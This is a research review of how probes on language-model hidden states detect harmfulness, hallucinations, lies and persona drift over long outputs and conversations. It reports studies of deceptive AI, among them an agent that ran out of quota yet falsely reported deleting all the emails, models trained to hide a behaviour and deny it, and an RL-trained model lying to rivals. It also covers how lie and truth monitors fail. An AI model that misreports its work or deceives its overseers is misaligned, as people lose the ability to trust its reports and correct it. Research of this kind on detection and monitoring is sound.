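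For their curves, Chrabąszcz and colleagues used a cumulative maximum. A small network φ turns each hidden state into a list of features, and the method keeps the highest value that each feature has reached so far:

u(t) = max over i ≤ t of φ(h(i)),  score(t) = w·u(t) + b.

The features in u(t) never decrease, but the score can fall because some weights in w are negative. For example, with two features weighted 1 and −1 and no offset, three successive tokens with feature values (3, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 2) have single-token scores of 3, 0 and −2 but cumulative scores of 3, 3 and 1. The first feature is absent from the second token, yet the cumulative score stays at 3. The cumulative curve falls only when features with negative weights reach new highs, so a plateau doesn't show that the original signal is still present at each token and can hide its sudden loss.

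The researchers next summarised each curve by features such as its slope, variance and final value, and trained a second classifier on them. The original probe's AUROC was below 0.70 in 34 of the 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. In these cases, the second classifier raised it by 0.217 on average. Some of the original probes were worse than chance. On one dataset, the probe for Gemma-4-12B scored 0.31, and the second classifier raised this to 0.80. The shape of the curve may not account for the whole gain, because the second classifier also learned from labels of the model's actual behaviour, while the original probe's labels came from existing datasets. For harmfulness, the most useful features described where the score settled, including the ratio of its final value to its highest.

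If Yin and colleagues averaged their curves over many prompts, they could have found a smooth plateau even if the score fluctuates widely from token to token within each response. If these fluctuations are independent, averaging 100 responses would reduce a typical movement of 0.26 to about 0.03. The plateau would then describe the average response. In a single response, a drop of 0.3 at the closing tokens would hardly stand out from the ordinary movement between tokens.

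This noise also complicates how Yin and colleagues used the cliff to select training data. They chose the 700 examples with the largest drop from the highest score in the trace to the final one. Fine-tuning on these reduced harmful answers to between 3% and 6%, nearly as low as the 1% to 2.5% with all 40,000 examples. But the highest of thousands of noisy scores may be close to 1 in most traces, so the selection would depend mainly on the final score. They don't compare these examples with 700 random ones, so we don't know how much selecting by the size of the drop helps.

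Reading representations at similar tokens avoids some of the noise. Chan and colleagues read only at the ends of sentences, where the token is usually a punctuation mark. The closing tokens are the same in every trace from a given model, and Zhang and colleagues' inserted header has the same advantage. A probe trained at such tokens still needs testing at other points in the trace before anyone relies on it there.

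## Truthfulness signals inside an answer

A 500-word biography may contain dozens of claims, and a wrong date in the third sentence doesn't make the fourth sentence false. A truthfulness probe's score should therefore rise and fall from claim to claim, and it need not trend in either direction over the whole answer. Harm, by contrast, can accumulate. A set of instructions for making a weapon is harmful as a whole, and each further step adds to the harm.

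Average probe scores over many answers can still show a trend, because models make more mistakes in longer texts. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that about 94.5% of the facts in 100-word biographies were correct, compared with 90.5% in biographies of around 500 words. If the first 100 words of the longer biographies were as accurate as the short ones, the rest would be only about 89.5% accurate. Suppose a probe gives false claims an average score of 0.85 and true ones 0.15, wherever they occur. Its average score would rise from 0.19 in the first 100 words to 0.22 in the rest, even though the model represents truth in the same way throughout. To detect a change in the signal itself, researchers have to compare true and false claims at the same point in the text.

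### The exact answer tokens

Early truthfulness probes usually read the last token of the answer or of the prompt. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found that probes work much better on exact answer tokens, the tokens whose replacement would change whether the answer is correct, whatever the model writes afterwards. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" qualifies. They let four Mistral and Llama models answer questions freely, labelled each answer as right or wrong, used a language model to find the exact answer tokens, and trained a separate probe for each token position they read.

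| Model and questions | End of question | Exact answer token | Last token of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, trivia | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, maths | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, trivia | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, maths | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

The table gives the probes' AUROC. On nearly all of the ten datasets, the signal was strong just after the prompt, weakened as the model wrote, peaked at the exact answer tokens and partly recovered at the end. Rotation can't explain the dip, because each position had its own probe. For Mistral's trivia answers, AUROC dropped from 0.85 to 0.71 by the last token. This means d′ fell from about 1.5 to 0.8, a loss of nearly half the separation. Llama's trivia answers lost very little separation.

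The models always wrote the most likely next token, so the prompt determined each answer, and random sampling can't explain why the probe at the end of the question did worse than the later probe. Either the model had not yet computed whatever separates right answers from wrong ones, or the later probe did better because it could use which answer was written, since some answers are wrong more often than others.

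Each of these questions asked for a single answer, so the experiment shows where to read the signal for one claim but not how it behaves over a series of claims. The probes also transferred only between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts.

### Signals from the question and from the answer

The hidden state at "Hartford" can draw on the question as well as on the word itself. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these sources in 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They blocked attention to the key words of the question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina", and checked whether the probe's classification of the answer changed. They called an example question-anchored if the classification changed and answer-anchored if it did not.

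This procedure would produce two groups even if the examples varied smoothly, so the researchers ran further tests. In token patching, they kept correct answers but replaced the key words in the question with those from another question. "It is Columbia" might then follow a question about the capital of France. The probe's prediction flipped far more often for question-anchored examples than for answer-anchored ones, and replacing random words had less effect. When the researchers removed the question entirely, the scores of answer-anchored examples hardly changed.

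The patched question makes the answer wrong in almost every case, so a signal for correctness should change, but the answer-anchored signal mostly stayed the same. It probably reflects whether an answer resembles those the model tends to get wrong, which would also explain why these examples involved more obscure subjects and had lower accuracy. A probe can predict errors well from this resemblance without any information about whether the answer fits the question.

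The paper's initial evidence for two distinct groups is weaker. Luo, Peng and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by the gradient of the probe's loss and found two clusters of values, one near zero. But the derivative of that loss with respect to the probe's raw output is p − y, where p is the predicted probability and y is the label. This derivative is close to zero whenever the probe is confidently right, so an example could fall in the near-zero cluster even if the question mattered.

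The question-anchored signal depends on attention to the prompt, which shares attention with a growing response. The signal may therefore weaken for a claim 1,000 tokens into a long answer, unless the answer restates its subject nearby. The answer-anchored signal depends only on the recent text, so it should last longer. The experiments used short factual questions, so they don't test these predictions.

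Detection improved when the researchers strengthened or weakened attention to the question according to the predicted group. For Llama-3-8B, AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.79 on the Natural Questions dataset and from 0.89 to 0.94 on PopQA.

### Invented entities in long answers

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes on answers with many claims. They asked models for detailed answers of up to 2,048 tokens on history, medicine, law and other subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet then marked the names, dates, citations and other entities in each answer and searched the web for evidence. The researchers counted an entity as hallucinated if the search found evidence against it or too little support for it.

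The labels are imperfect. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. In a test with deliberately inserted errors, the labeling procedure caught 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Some mistakes don't belong to any entity, for example when a text credits a real scientist with someone else's real discovery. The annotator sometimes marked the whole phrase in such cases.

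A marked span can be longer than the error in it. Suppose a model writes about Marie Curie: "She was born in Warsaw. She won her first Nobel Prize in 1905. She died in 1934." The first and third claims are true, but the prize came in 1903. Suppose also that the tokenizer splits each year in two, and that a probe for false claims gives these invented scores:

| Span | Token scores | Highest score | Correct label |
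|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 0.10 | 0.10 | true |
| 1905 | 0.30 for "19", 0.85 for "05" | 0.85 | false |
| 1934 | 0.20 for "19", 0.15 for "34" | 0.20 | true |

The other 17 tokens, including the full stops, all score 0.05, so a probe that reads only the final full stop misses the error. The average over all 22 tokens is 0.11, and it would be 0.08 if the model had written 1903 and "03" had scored 0.15. Only the scores at the dates clearly reveal the mistake. The scores for the three claims rise and then fall when plotted against depth, but neither change is evidence about fading.

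Training on every token would penalise this probe for its low score on the "19" of 1905, even though those digits are correct. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two losses:

L = (1 − ω) Σᵢ wᵢ · BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, max over i in s of pᵢ).

Here pᵢ is the probe's score at token i, yᵢ is that token's label, yₛ is the label of span s, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for a yes-or-no prediction. The weight wᵢ is 10 inside a marked span and 1 elsewhere. In the first term, the unweighted loss for the "19" of 1905 is −ln 0.30 = 1.20. The second term uses only the highest score in the span, so its loss is −ln 0.85 = 0.16. For a true span, the second term is low only if every token scores low. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns first from all tokens and later mainly from the most informative token in each span.

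On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe detected hallucinated entities with an AUROC of 0.87. A version that also trained small additions to the model's weights reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between sampled answers, reached 0.71. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the two probes caught 65% and 72% of the hallucinated entities. These results combine entities from all parts of the answers, so they could hide a decline in the probes' performance towards the end.

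Probes trained only on long answers scored less than 0.05 AUROC below trivia-trained probes on short trivia answers. The trivia-trained probes scored about 0.10 below the long-answer probes on long answers. Length may not be the only reason for this larger gap, because the trivia-trained probes were not trained on borderline cases. The trivia set contained only questions that the model had answered correctly in all five attempts or in none.

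The probes also worked on text from other models. With the version that adapts the model's weights, AUROC usually changed by only 0.02 to 0.04 when one model processed another model's answer. A model can therefore reconstruct most of the signal from the words and its own knowledge, without access to the internal state of the model that wrote them.

Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the linear probe with a small neural network and reported that AUROC rose from 0.90 to 0.95 on answers from Qwen2.5-7B. The share of errors caught at a 10% false-alarm rate rose only from 69% to 70%. Their table gives identical figures for AUROC and accuracy, to four decimal places, so one of the two is probably a mistake.

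### Accuracy at different depths

In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report how accurately probes detect errors at different points in a reasoning trace. They treated each sentence as a step and had Claude 4.5 label whether it introduced an incorrect or unsupported statement. Their probes averaged the hidden states within a step, in most versions giving more weight to later tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC fell from about 0.89 in the first third of the trace to 0.82 in the last third, but the share of errors caught at a fixed threshold rose from about a third to over 80%.

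The two trends are compatible if the scores of correct and incorrect steps both rose. The reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that false alarms increased from 2–5% of correct steps to about a third. The first figure is a range because the numbers reported for early steps don't agree exactly. In the simple model with Gaussian noise, both classes would have shifted towards the hallucinated side by roughly 1.5 standard deviations, while the gap between them shrank a little. An operator who looked only at how many errors the probe caught would think it had improved.

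Lu and colleagues attribute the lower AUROC to accumulated context, which makes new errors harder to tell from normal steps. The rising error rate can explain the upward shift in scores. By the same calculation, roughly a tenth of early steps contained an error but more than half of late ones did, so a probe trained on all depths together will learn to score late steps higher. Earlier mistakes could also raise the scores of later steps. In the Llama data, 39% of steps introduced an error, while for 59% the reasoning up to that point already rested on one. A valid deduction from a false premise counts as correct under the first label, but its hidden state may resemble that of an error. The researchers used a single probe for all depths, so it is unclear how much of the decline in AUROC a refitted probe would recover.

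When one label covers the whole answer, evidence for it can accumulate as the answer gets longer. *DRIFT* (2026) describes a detector trained on questions with complete answers and tested on partial answers. On multi-step exam questions for Qwen2.5-7B, its AUROC was 4.9 points higher with the full answer than with the first 5%. The detector predicted whether the answer as a whole was correct, so this rise doesn't contradict the decline that Lu and colleagues found for individual steps.

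A hallucination detector can score well using only the position of a mentioned object in the text. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied image captions, where models more often mention objects that aren't there towards the end. A baseline that used only the object's relative position in the caption had an average AUROC of 0.805 over six models, compared with 0.813 for the best of five detectors based on internal signals.

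Chen and colleagues tested whether the detectors relied on position by deleting the sentences before an object or replacing them with text unrelated to the image. Both changes remove the earlier content, but only deletion moves the object much closer to the start of the caption. For two detectors based on attention weights, position accounted for 93% and 98% of the resulting drop in score. This finding may not carry over to trained probes on text-only answers, because these detectors are fixed formulas and were tested on captions. But a trained probe has even more opportunity to learn position, so position alone is a useful baseline for any study of truthfulness in long text.

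### Instructions and types of claim

The truth direction can also depend on context. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on Llama and Gemma models' internal representations of true and false statements. In one version, the prompt was just the statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France." In another, the prompt asked whether the statement was correct and ended with "Answer:". For simple facts, the directions from the two versions were almost perpendicular in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on the first version and applied unchanged to the second lost much of their accuracy on some tasks and layers.

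The probed token was a full stop in one prompt and a colon in the other, which could have caused the difference. Poulis and colleagues checked this by ending the second prompt with "Answer." instead, and the direction barely changed. When they kept the question but dropped the word "Answer", the direction aligned closely with the one for the bare statement. Prompts that began with nonsense or a neutral instruction and ended with "Answer:" also changed the direction, though less than a request to judge the statement did.

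The cue to answer thus seems to matter more than the punctuation or the instruction alone. It requires the model to give a verdict, much as the inserted assistant header does for harmfulness. A direction learned there may not work on a date in the middle of a paragraph, even if the model represents truth in both places.

How well a truth probe works also depends on the type of claim. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on plain statements about cities had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, meaning it ranked false statements above true ones. This reversal had disappeared by the middle layers. Counting remained a problem at layer 25, where a probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country scored only 0.57 on similar statements about five cities, while a refitted probe reached 0.82. For arithmetic with three operations, even a refitted probe did poorly.

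A long answer can contain all of these types of claim. If it opens with plain facts and later turns to counts or calculations, a frozen probe will perform worse later in the answer even if generation depth has no effect. A comparison across depths therefore needs claims of the same type at each depth. Poulis and colleagues read only the final token of short statements that the model did not write, so their results show how context changes the direction but do not show how the direction changes as a model writes.

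### Lies as a separate target

A model can state something false because it has the fact wrong, or despite representing the opposite as true. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, defines only the second case as a lie. A truthfulness probe should flag both cases, and a lie detector only the second.

After the answer, they ask the model whether it lied in its last message, and their probe reads the hidden state at the yes-or-no token of its reply rather than at any token in the answer. Like the inserted header, this token is a fixed readout position. They trained the probe on conversations in which models had told the truth, had lied and then confessed, or had lied and then denied it, so the probe can't simply copy the model's reply.

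On models prompted to lie about trivia, the lie detector's median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed) was 0.81. It fell to 0.65 on a harder test, which used 13 models trained to behave in a hidden way and deny it. Some of these models assumed that the user was female but denied having any idea of the user's gender. A probe that averages over the tokens of the answer, following earlier work by Apollo Research, fell further, from 0.85 to 0.52.

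However, both probes had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained models, so they were about equally good at separating lies from honest answers. The follow-up probe's advantage came from its threshold, and Cooney and colleagues had set both probes' thresholds on ordinary conversations. A judge that read the model's written reasoning did best, at 0.82, but the researchers had selected trained-model responses whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

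The direction that separates lies from honest answers differs between kinds of lie, even at a fixed token. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at the end of a similar follow-up question. Frozen probes had an average AUROC of 0.41 over four kinds of lie and 0.12 in the worst case, a clear reversal. Refitted probes scored between 0.75 and 1.00 at the same token, but this doesn't prove that a clean signal for lying was present, because they could have learned other differences between the lies and the honest answers in each dataset.

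Neither study shows whether the signal changes with position. A follow-up question gives one reading for the whole message, so it doesn't show which of three claims was the lie. The trivia answers were also short. To test the effect of distance, researchers would need to follow the same lie with different amounts of honest text before asking the question.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI agents that use simulated email, shopping and music services, provides longer records, averaging 16 turns. The tasks put the agents under pressure, for example through a failing tool or a notice from a manager, and an automated judge compares the agents' reports with what they did. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of its query quota and deleted no emails, but reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones.

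The researchers replayed these records through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its hidden states, so the probes measure what a reader can detect in the record, not the state of the agent that wrote it. Each record's score is the highest probe score on any token the agent wrote. For explicit false claims, AUROC was 0.979, but the probe caught only 7 of 37 deceptive records when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of neutral turns. It caught 21 at a 2% false-alarm rate and all 37 at 5%.

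The maximum also depends on the record's length, because each turn adds another chance of a false alarm. If turns were independent, a 1% false-alarm rate per turn would flag about 15% of honest 16-turn records, and a 5% rate would flag 56%. The maximum doesn't show whether false reports are harder to detect late in a record.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues varied the timing of a manager's notice in a behavioural test. They chose 24 tasks in which Gemini 3.8 Flash had deceived the user after receiving the notice at the start, then reran them with the notice delayed. When it arrived at turn 2, 12 of 23 runs were deceptive. The delay may not be the reason for the drop, because the tasks were chosen for having already led to deception. Behaviour varies between runs, so some reruns might have been honest even with the notice at the start. The test also measured only how often the agent deceived, not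 how well a probe detects deception at different turns.

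## When a conversation reverses what the model represents as true

A truth probe that works on single questions can fail after a longer conversation with the same model. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) described truth directions as context sensitive. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked one such direction across turns, mainly in Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. After some conversations, the direction ranked wrong answers above right ones, but only for questions related to the conversation.

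### Scoring both answers at every turn

The researchers used yes/no questions, with "yes" and "no" correct equally often. Generic questions covered basic science, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and the model's identity. Other questions concerned the subject of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

At each turn, the researchers appended a yes-or-no question as the user's next message and ran the model twice, once with "Yes" as its reply and once with "No". They read the hidden state at the answer token in both runs. This shows how the model represents the right and the wrong answer to the same question, regardless of which one it would have given.

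A logistic regression trained on generic questions gives each answer a a score φ(q, a), its output before the logistic function. The margin compares the two answers to every question q:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

where a⁺ is the factual answer and a⁻ the other one. If the factual answer to a question scores 2 and the other −2, the question adds 4 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 1.5, it subtracts 2.5. A shift common to both answers cancels out. A negative margin means that the wrong answers score higher on balance, though a few large reversals could outweigh several questions that have not flipped.

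### Opposite day

In a warm-up experiment, the user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples follow, including one in which the model says all the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica. The margin for new science questions shrank after the announcement and became negative after the examples. A direction for ethics, found in the same way, also reversed, and both results also appeared in Qwen3 14B.

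Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their probe had learned which answer is appropriate for the model to give. In ordinary conversation, this is nearly always the factual answer, so the training labels fit both appropriateness and factuality.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied this confound in a game. The prompt states a secret bit, and the model should report it correctly to an ally but report the opposite to a rival. With allies, the true answer and the expected answer are identical. With rivals they are opposites, so any probe trained only on ally trials obeys

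AUROC for the true answer + AUROC for the expected answer = 1

on rival trials. Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to make Gemma-2-9B lie to every rival. A probe trained on ally trials then scored 0.006 for the truth on rival trials, while one trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same hidden states. The second probe had about twice as much training data and may detect a retained copy of the prompt, but its success shows that the near-zero score did not mean that the information was gone.

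Refitting a probe can produce the reversal. With one wording of the instructions to Llama-3.1-8B, a probe refitted on ally trials scored 0.080 on rival trials, while a probe fitted with another wording and then frozen scored 0.986. Both probes scored perfectly on ally trials. A refitted probe is therefore a fair test of what the hidden states contain only if its training examples separate the truth from the expected answer.

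Lampinen and colleagues applied a similar remedy by retraining their probe on generic questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt, with labels always based on the facts. They used this version for the main analyses of longer conversations.

### Consciousness and chakras

The researchers then replayed two existing scripts through Gemma as though Gemma had written the model's side. One was part of a published conversation about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in Indian spiritual traditions) and eventually calls itself a god.

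In both cases, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions about the conversation's subject became negative. The probe trained without opposite day gave similar results, so the retraining had not prevented the reversal. The reversal appeared around layers 24 to 26, the first where factuality was reliably readable, and continued through the later layers. In the consciousness conversation, all answers also shifted somewhat towards the non-factual side.

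Gemma's own answers changed too. The table gives the share it answered correctly, with denial of consciousness counted as correct.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
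| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so a score of 0% means that Gemma systematically answered wrong. The 36.4% on consciousness is less clear, because it would fit eight correct answers out of only 22, which could easily happen by chance. The drop in the score on identity questions after the chakras conversation suggests that the change extended beyond chakras, perhaps because the model had been calling itself a god.

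### Reversal for some content

The frozen probe kept working on generic questions, while the answers about chakras or consciousness moved to the other side of its direction. The reversal was therefore limited to some content. If the whole truth axis had rotated, the probe would have failed on generic questions too.

The way Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer favours this result. They chose it partly by how well the probe classified generic questions within the conversations themselves, so they were more likely to pick a layer where the direction still worked. However, the generic questions scored above the conversation-specific ones at every layer they examined.

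If someone uses basic science questions to check a monitoring probe during a conversation, the results would suggest that the probe still works, even while it misclassifies the claims under discussion.

Other kinds of context do change the direction. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (*How Context Shapes Truth*, 2026) instructed four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters to support or refute statements, with and without a relevant passage. For each statement, they subtracted the hidden state before a false completion from the one before a true completion. They then measured the angle between the vectors obtained with and without the passage. It was near 90 degrees in early layers and smaller in the middle ones, but never reached zero. Passages that contradicted the model's stored knowledge changed the direction more than passages that agreed with it. Each vector comes from a single statement, so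 some of the angle may reflect features of the statement unrelated to truth.

Lampinen and colleagues also tried contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no labels of true and false. It looks for a probe that gives the "Yes" and "No" answers to a question opposite and confident probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, by minimising

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The analysis included only the 70 of 100 runs whose probes correctly classified at least 90% of held-out generic questions without a conversation. After the long conversations, these probes were often at or below chance on questions about the conversation's subject. Many also fell below chance on generic questions, so here the direction itself had become unreliable.

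### Arguments, stories and corrections

The change can reverse again within a message or two. In one script, two copies of a language model argue over whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the model's representations of questions about consciousness switched back and forth depending on which side it was playing.

A correction had a similar but weaker effect. The researchers extended the chakras conversation with an exchange in which the user says the model has been undergoing evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions moved substantially back towards the factual side but did not become clearly positive. The margin for generic questions unexpectedly shrank, though Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

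Fiction changed the margins much less than the conversations did. A story about a civilisation inside the sun barely moved them, and a story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name had a somewhat larger effect. In both cases the user had asked for a story, so the text was openly fictional.

The representations reversed in much the same way whether Gemma read a replayed consciousness conversation it had not written or wrote its own replies to the same user messages. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the reversals were similar but somewhat weaker. The 4-billion-parameter model showed little change, possibly because it processes long context less well. Qwen3 14B could not provide a comparison on consciousness because it answered only 52.2% of those questions correctly even without a conversation.

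Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations because each required its own set of questions. They also note that asking a question may change the state they want to measure, for example by shifting the role the model is playing. Inserting an assistant header to read harmfulness has the same drawback.

### Role-play or changed belief

Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that the representations adapt to the role the model is playing. Their best evidence is the argument between two copies of the model, because a lasting change of belief should not reverse whenever the speaker changes. The stories also fit this explanation, since the model was narrating them rather than speaking as one of the characters. The similarity between replayed and newly written conversations is weaker evidence, because a model could also change its beliefs by reading a conversation.

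Much depends on what "belief" means. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief shift as a change in a model's stated answers or its actions after it has taken in a context c:

p(y | x) → p(y | x, c),

where x is a question and y the response. By this definition, the chakras conversation changed Gemma's beliefs, whether or not it was playing a role. The two explanations compete only if a belief must be more stable than a role.

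However, playing a role does not always change what the model represents as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B system prompts for 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin. The model identified itself as the persona in every test response. Yet a truth probe scored false claims the person would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light, only slightly higher than false claims the person would have rejected.

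Fine-tuning the model on answers written in character had little more effect. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones 1, it raised the score of the persona's false beliefs by 0.05. When a user challenged these beliefs, the fine-tuned models defended only 14% of them. The probe's score weakly predicted which ones they would defend. They defended about 7% of statements scoring one standard deviation below average and 27% of those scoring one standard deviation above.

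If role-play explains the reversals in Gemma, something more than adopting a character must be involved. One possibility is the model's earlier messages, which commit it to particular claims. The readout also differed, since Sturgeon and colleagues took it from statements in the user's message rather than from the model's answers, although they report similar results with the statements in the model's turn.

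### Truth and the expected answer

A third explanation is that the probe tracks the answer the model will give or defend, which usually happens to be true. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) shows how common such confusions are. In one test, the system prompt requires an answer in square brackets, and each probe scores a wrong answer in the right format, "[11]", and a correct one in the wrong format, "(13)". Eight of nine existing probes on Llama 3.3 70B ranked the wrong answers higher.

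The researchers also had models play characters such as a flat-earther and a Ptolemaic astronomer. They placed the character's false answer and the ordinary assistant's correct answer after the same persona prompt, so that the label could not be inferred from the prompt alone. On Gemma 3 27B, a probe built by contrasting instructions to be honest with instructions to be untruthful had an AUROC of 0.982 when each answer followed its original prompt, but 0.201 when both followed the persona prompt. On Gemma 4 31B, the follow-up probe of Cooney and colleagues, which uses a question about whether the model lied, fell from 1.000 to 0.171.

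A new probe did much better. Its training data included questions with system prompts that required a factually wrong answer, and both answers were labelled according to whether they were actually true. On Gemma 3 27B, it scored 0.900 under the persona prompts, but only 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. So this model can play a character who denies a fact while its hidden states still separate the true answer from the false one.

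Opposite-day retraining uses nearly the same method on the same model, but it didn't prevent the reversals. One reason may be that the new probe reads the token that ends the model's turn, while Lampinen and colleagues read the "Yes" or "No" token. On Llama, moving an older truth probe from the statement's last token to the end-of-turn token, without changing its training statements, raised its AUROC under persona prompts from 0.607 to 0.898.

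Conversation length may be another reason. The persona tests use a single question and answer, and von Klinski and colleagues leave gradual drift over many turns to future work. Nobody has reported whether their probe would still rank the chakra answers correctly at the end of that conversation. If it did, the reversal would be limited to one direction and readout position, and the model would still represent the truth elsewhere.

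### A probe frozen after the first answer

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested more directly whether a probe tracks the truth or the answer a model sticks with. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions. Tran averaged the last layer's hidden states over each answer's tokens and trained a linear probe to predict whether the answer was correct. The user then asked again, agreed, challenged the answer and proposed a wrong one, or challenged it and proposed the right one. The frozen probe scored the model's second answer.

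Asking again corrected none of the 81 wrong answers, while supplying the right answer corrected 65. Proposing a wrong answer turned 30 right answers into wrong ones.

When the user asked again and the model's answer stayed wrong, the probe's average score rose by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, although a measure of truth should not rise in that case. The average rose by 0.64 when the answer changed from wrong to right and fell by 0.35 when the user talked the model out of a right answer. Tran concludes that in this model the probe's score correlates with an answer's persistence rather than its truth.

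The persistence reading fits some of these changes better than others. When an answer changed, the score moved in the direction expected if it tracks truth. Only the rise for unchanged wrong answers is evidence against the score tracking truth, and an upward shift common to all second answers could produce that rise. Such a shift would barely show in the correct answers, because the probe was trained on these same questions and already scored the correct first answers close to 1.

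Tran also repeated the analysis on questions that the probe was not trained on. The rise for persistent wrong answers was still 0.32 in Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama-3-8B, it was 0.20 after the user asked again and 0.12 after the user agreed. Four other models showed no consistent rise, and in Mistral-7B and Phi-4 the score fell.

After the user proposed a wrong answer, the frozen probe's held-out AUROC in Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 0.848 to 0.649. The separation in d′ fell by more than half, from about 1.45 to 0.54, but did not reverse. When Tran asked the model whether its own answer was true, the probability it gave to "true" separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.852 before the user's reply and 0.862 after it. The model could therefore still distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, even though the probe had become much worse at it.

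These results give the persistence explanation some support in two models. They do not settle what happened in Gemma, where the probe compared two supplied answers to the same question instead of scoring the answer the model wrote.

### Steering in the opposite direction

The effect of an intervention can also change over a conversation. For their steering experiments, Lampinen and colleagues found a direction at the token just before the answer that separates questions whose correct answer is "Yes" from those whose correct answer is "No". With no preceding conversation, adding this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes". After the chakras conversation, the same intervention made Gemma more likely to answer "No" to the chakra questions. For the consciousness questions, its effect was similar before and after the conversation, so a reversal at one point in one conversation does not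 predict what will happen in another.

This direction comes from a different token than the factuality direction, so the experiment does not show that the reversed factuality scores influence what Gemma says. Lampinen and colleagues also did not identify the mechanism behind either change. A direction can accurately reveal what is true and still have little effect on the answer. In Jayabahu's game, the direction that recovered the secret bit perfectly made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful when it was added to the lying Gemma model's hidden states.

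## Task intent, instructions and persona over long outputs

If a system prompt tells a travel chatbot to reply only in French and a user asks for a three-day plan for London, the task is to write the plan, the standing instruction is to use French, and the persona is the helpful assistant who writes it. Each can change without the others. The model may switch to English halfway through but still finish the plan, or it may stay in French but start writing as an old sailor. Researchers call all such changes "drift" but measure them differently. Persona studies mostly track a direction in activation space, instruction studies mostly score the text, and task studies often train probes to detect a second goal.

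### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that separates a chat model's default character from the other characters it can play. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester or ghost, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 responses. A language model judged which responses were fully in character, and the average hidden state over all tokens of those responses became the role vector. The axis at each layer is

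v = mean(h of default assistant responses) − mean(role vectors).

Roles such as consultant and reviewer lie near the assistant end of the axis, and roles such as bard and ghost lie near the other end. The direction along which the role vectors vary most was computed without the assistant's responses. Its cosine similarity with the axis was still above 0.71 in the middle layer of every model, so likeness to the assistant is also the main difference among the roles.

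Steering the models towards the assistant end of the direction also made them less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt assigned them a villainous persona. They became more likely to claim a human name or a life history when steered away from it.

### Persona across turns

Lu and colleagues tracked the persona over time by having each model talk with a user simulated by another language model. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains and repeated the experiment with three different simulated users. The models stayed close to the assistant end during coding and writing help but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

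The researchers then tried to predict the model's position on the axis from the user's latest message. They turned each message into an embedding and fitted a linear regression. The regression explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the position of the next response, but only 10% of the variance in the change in position from the previous response.

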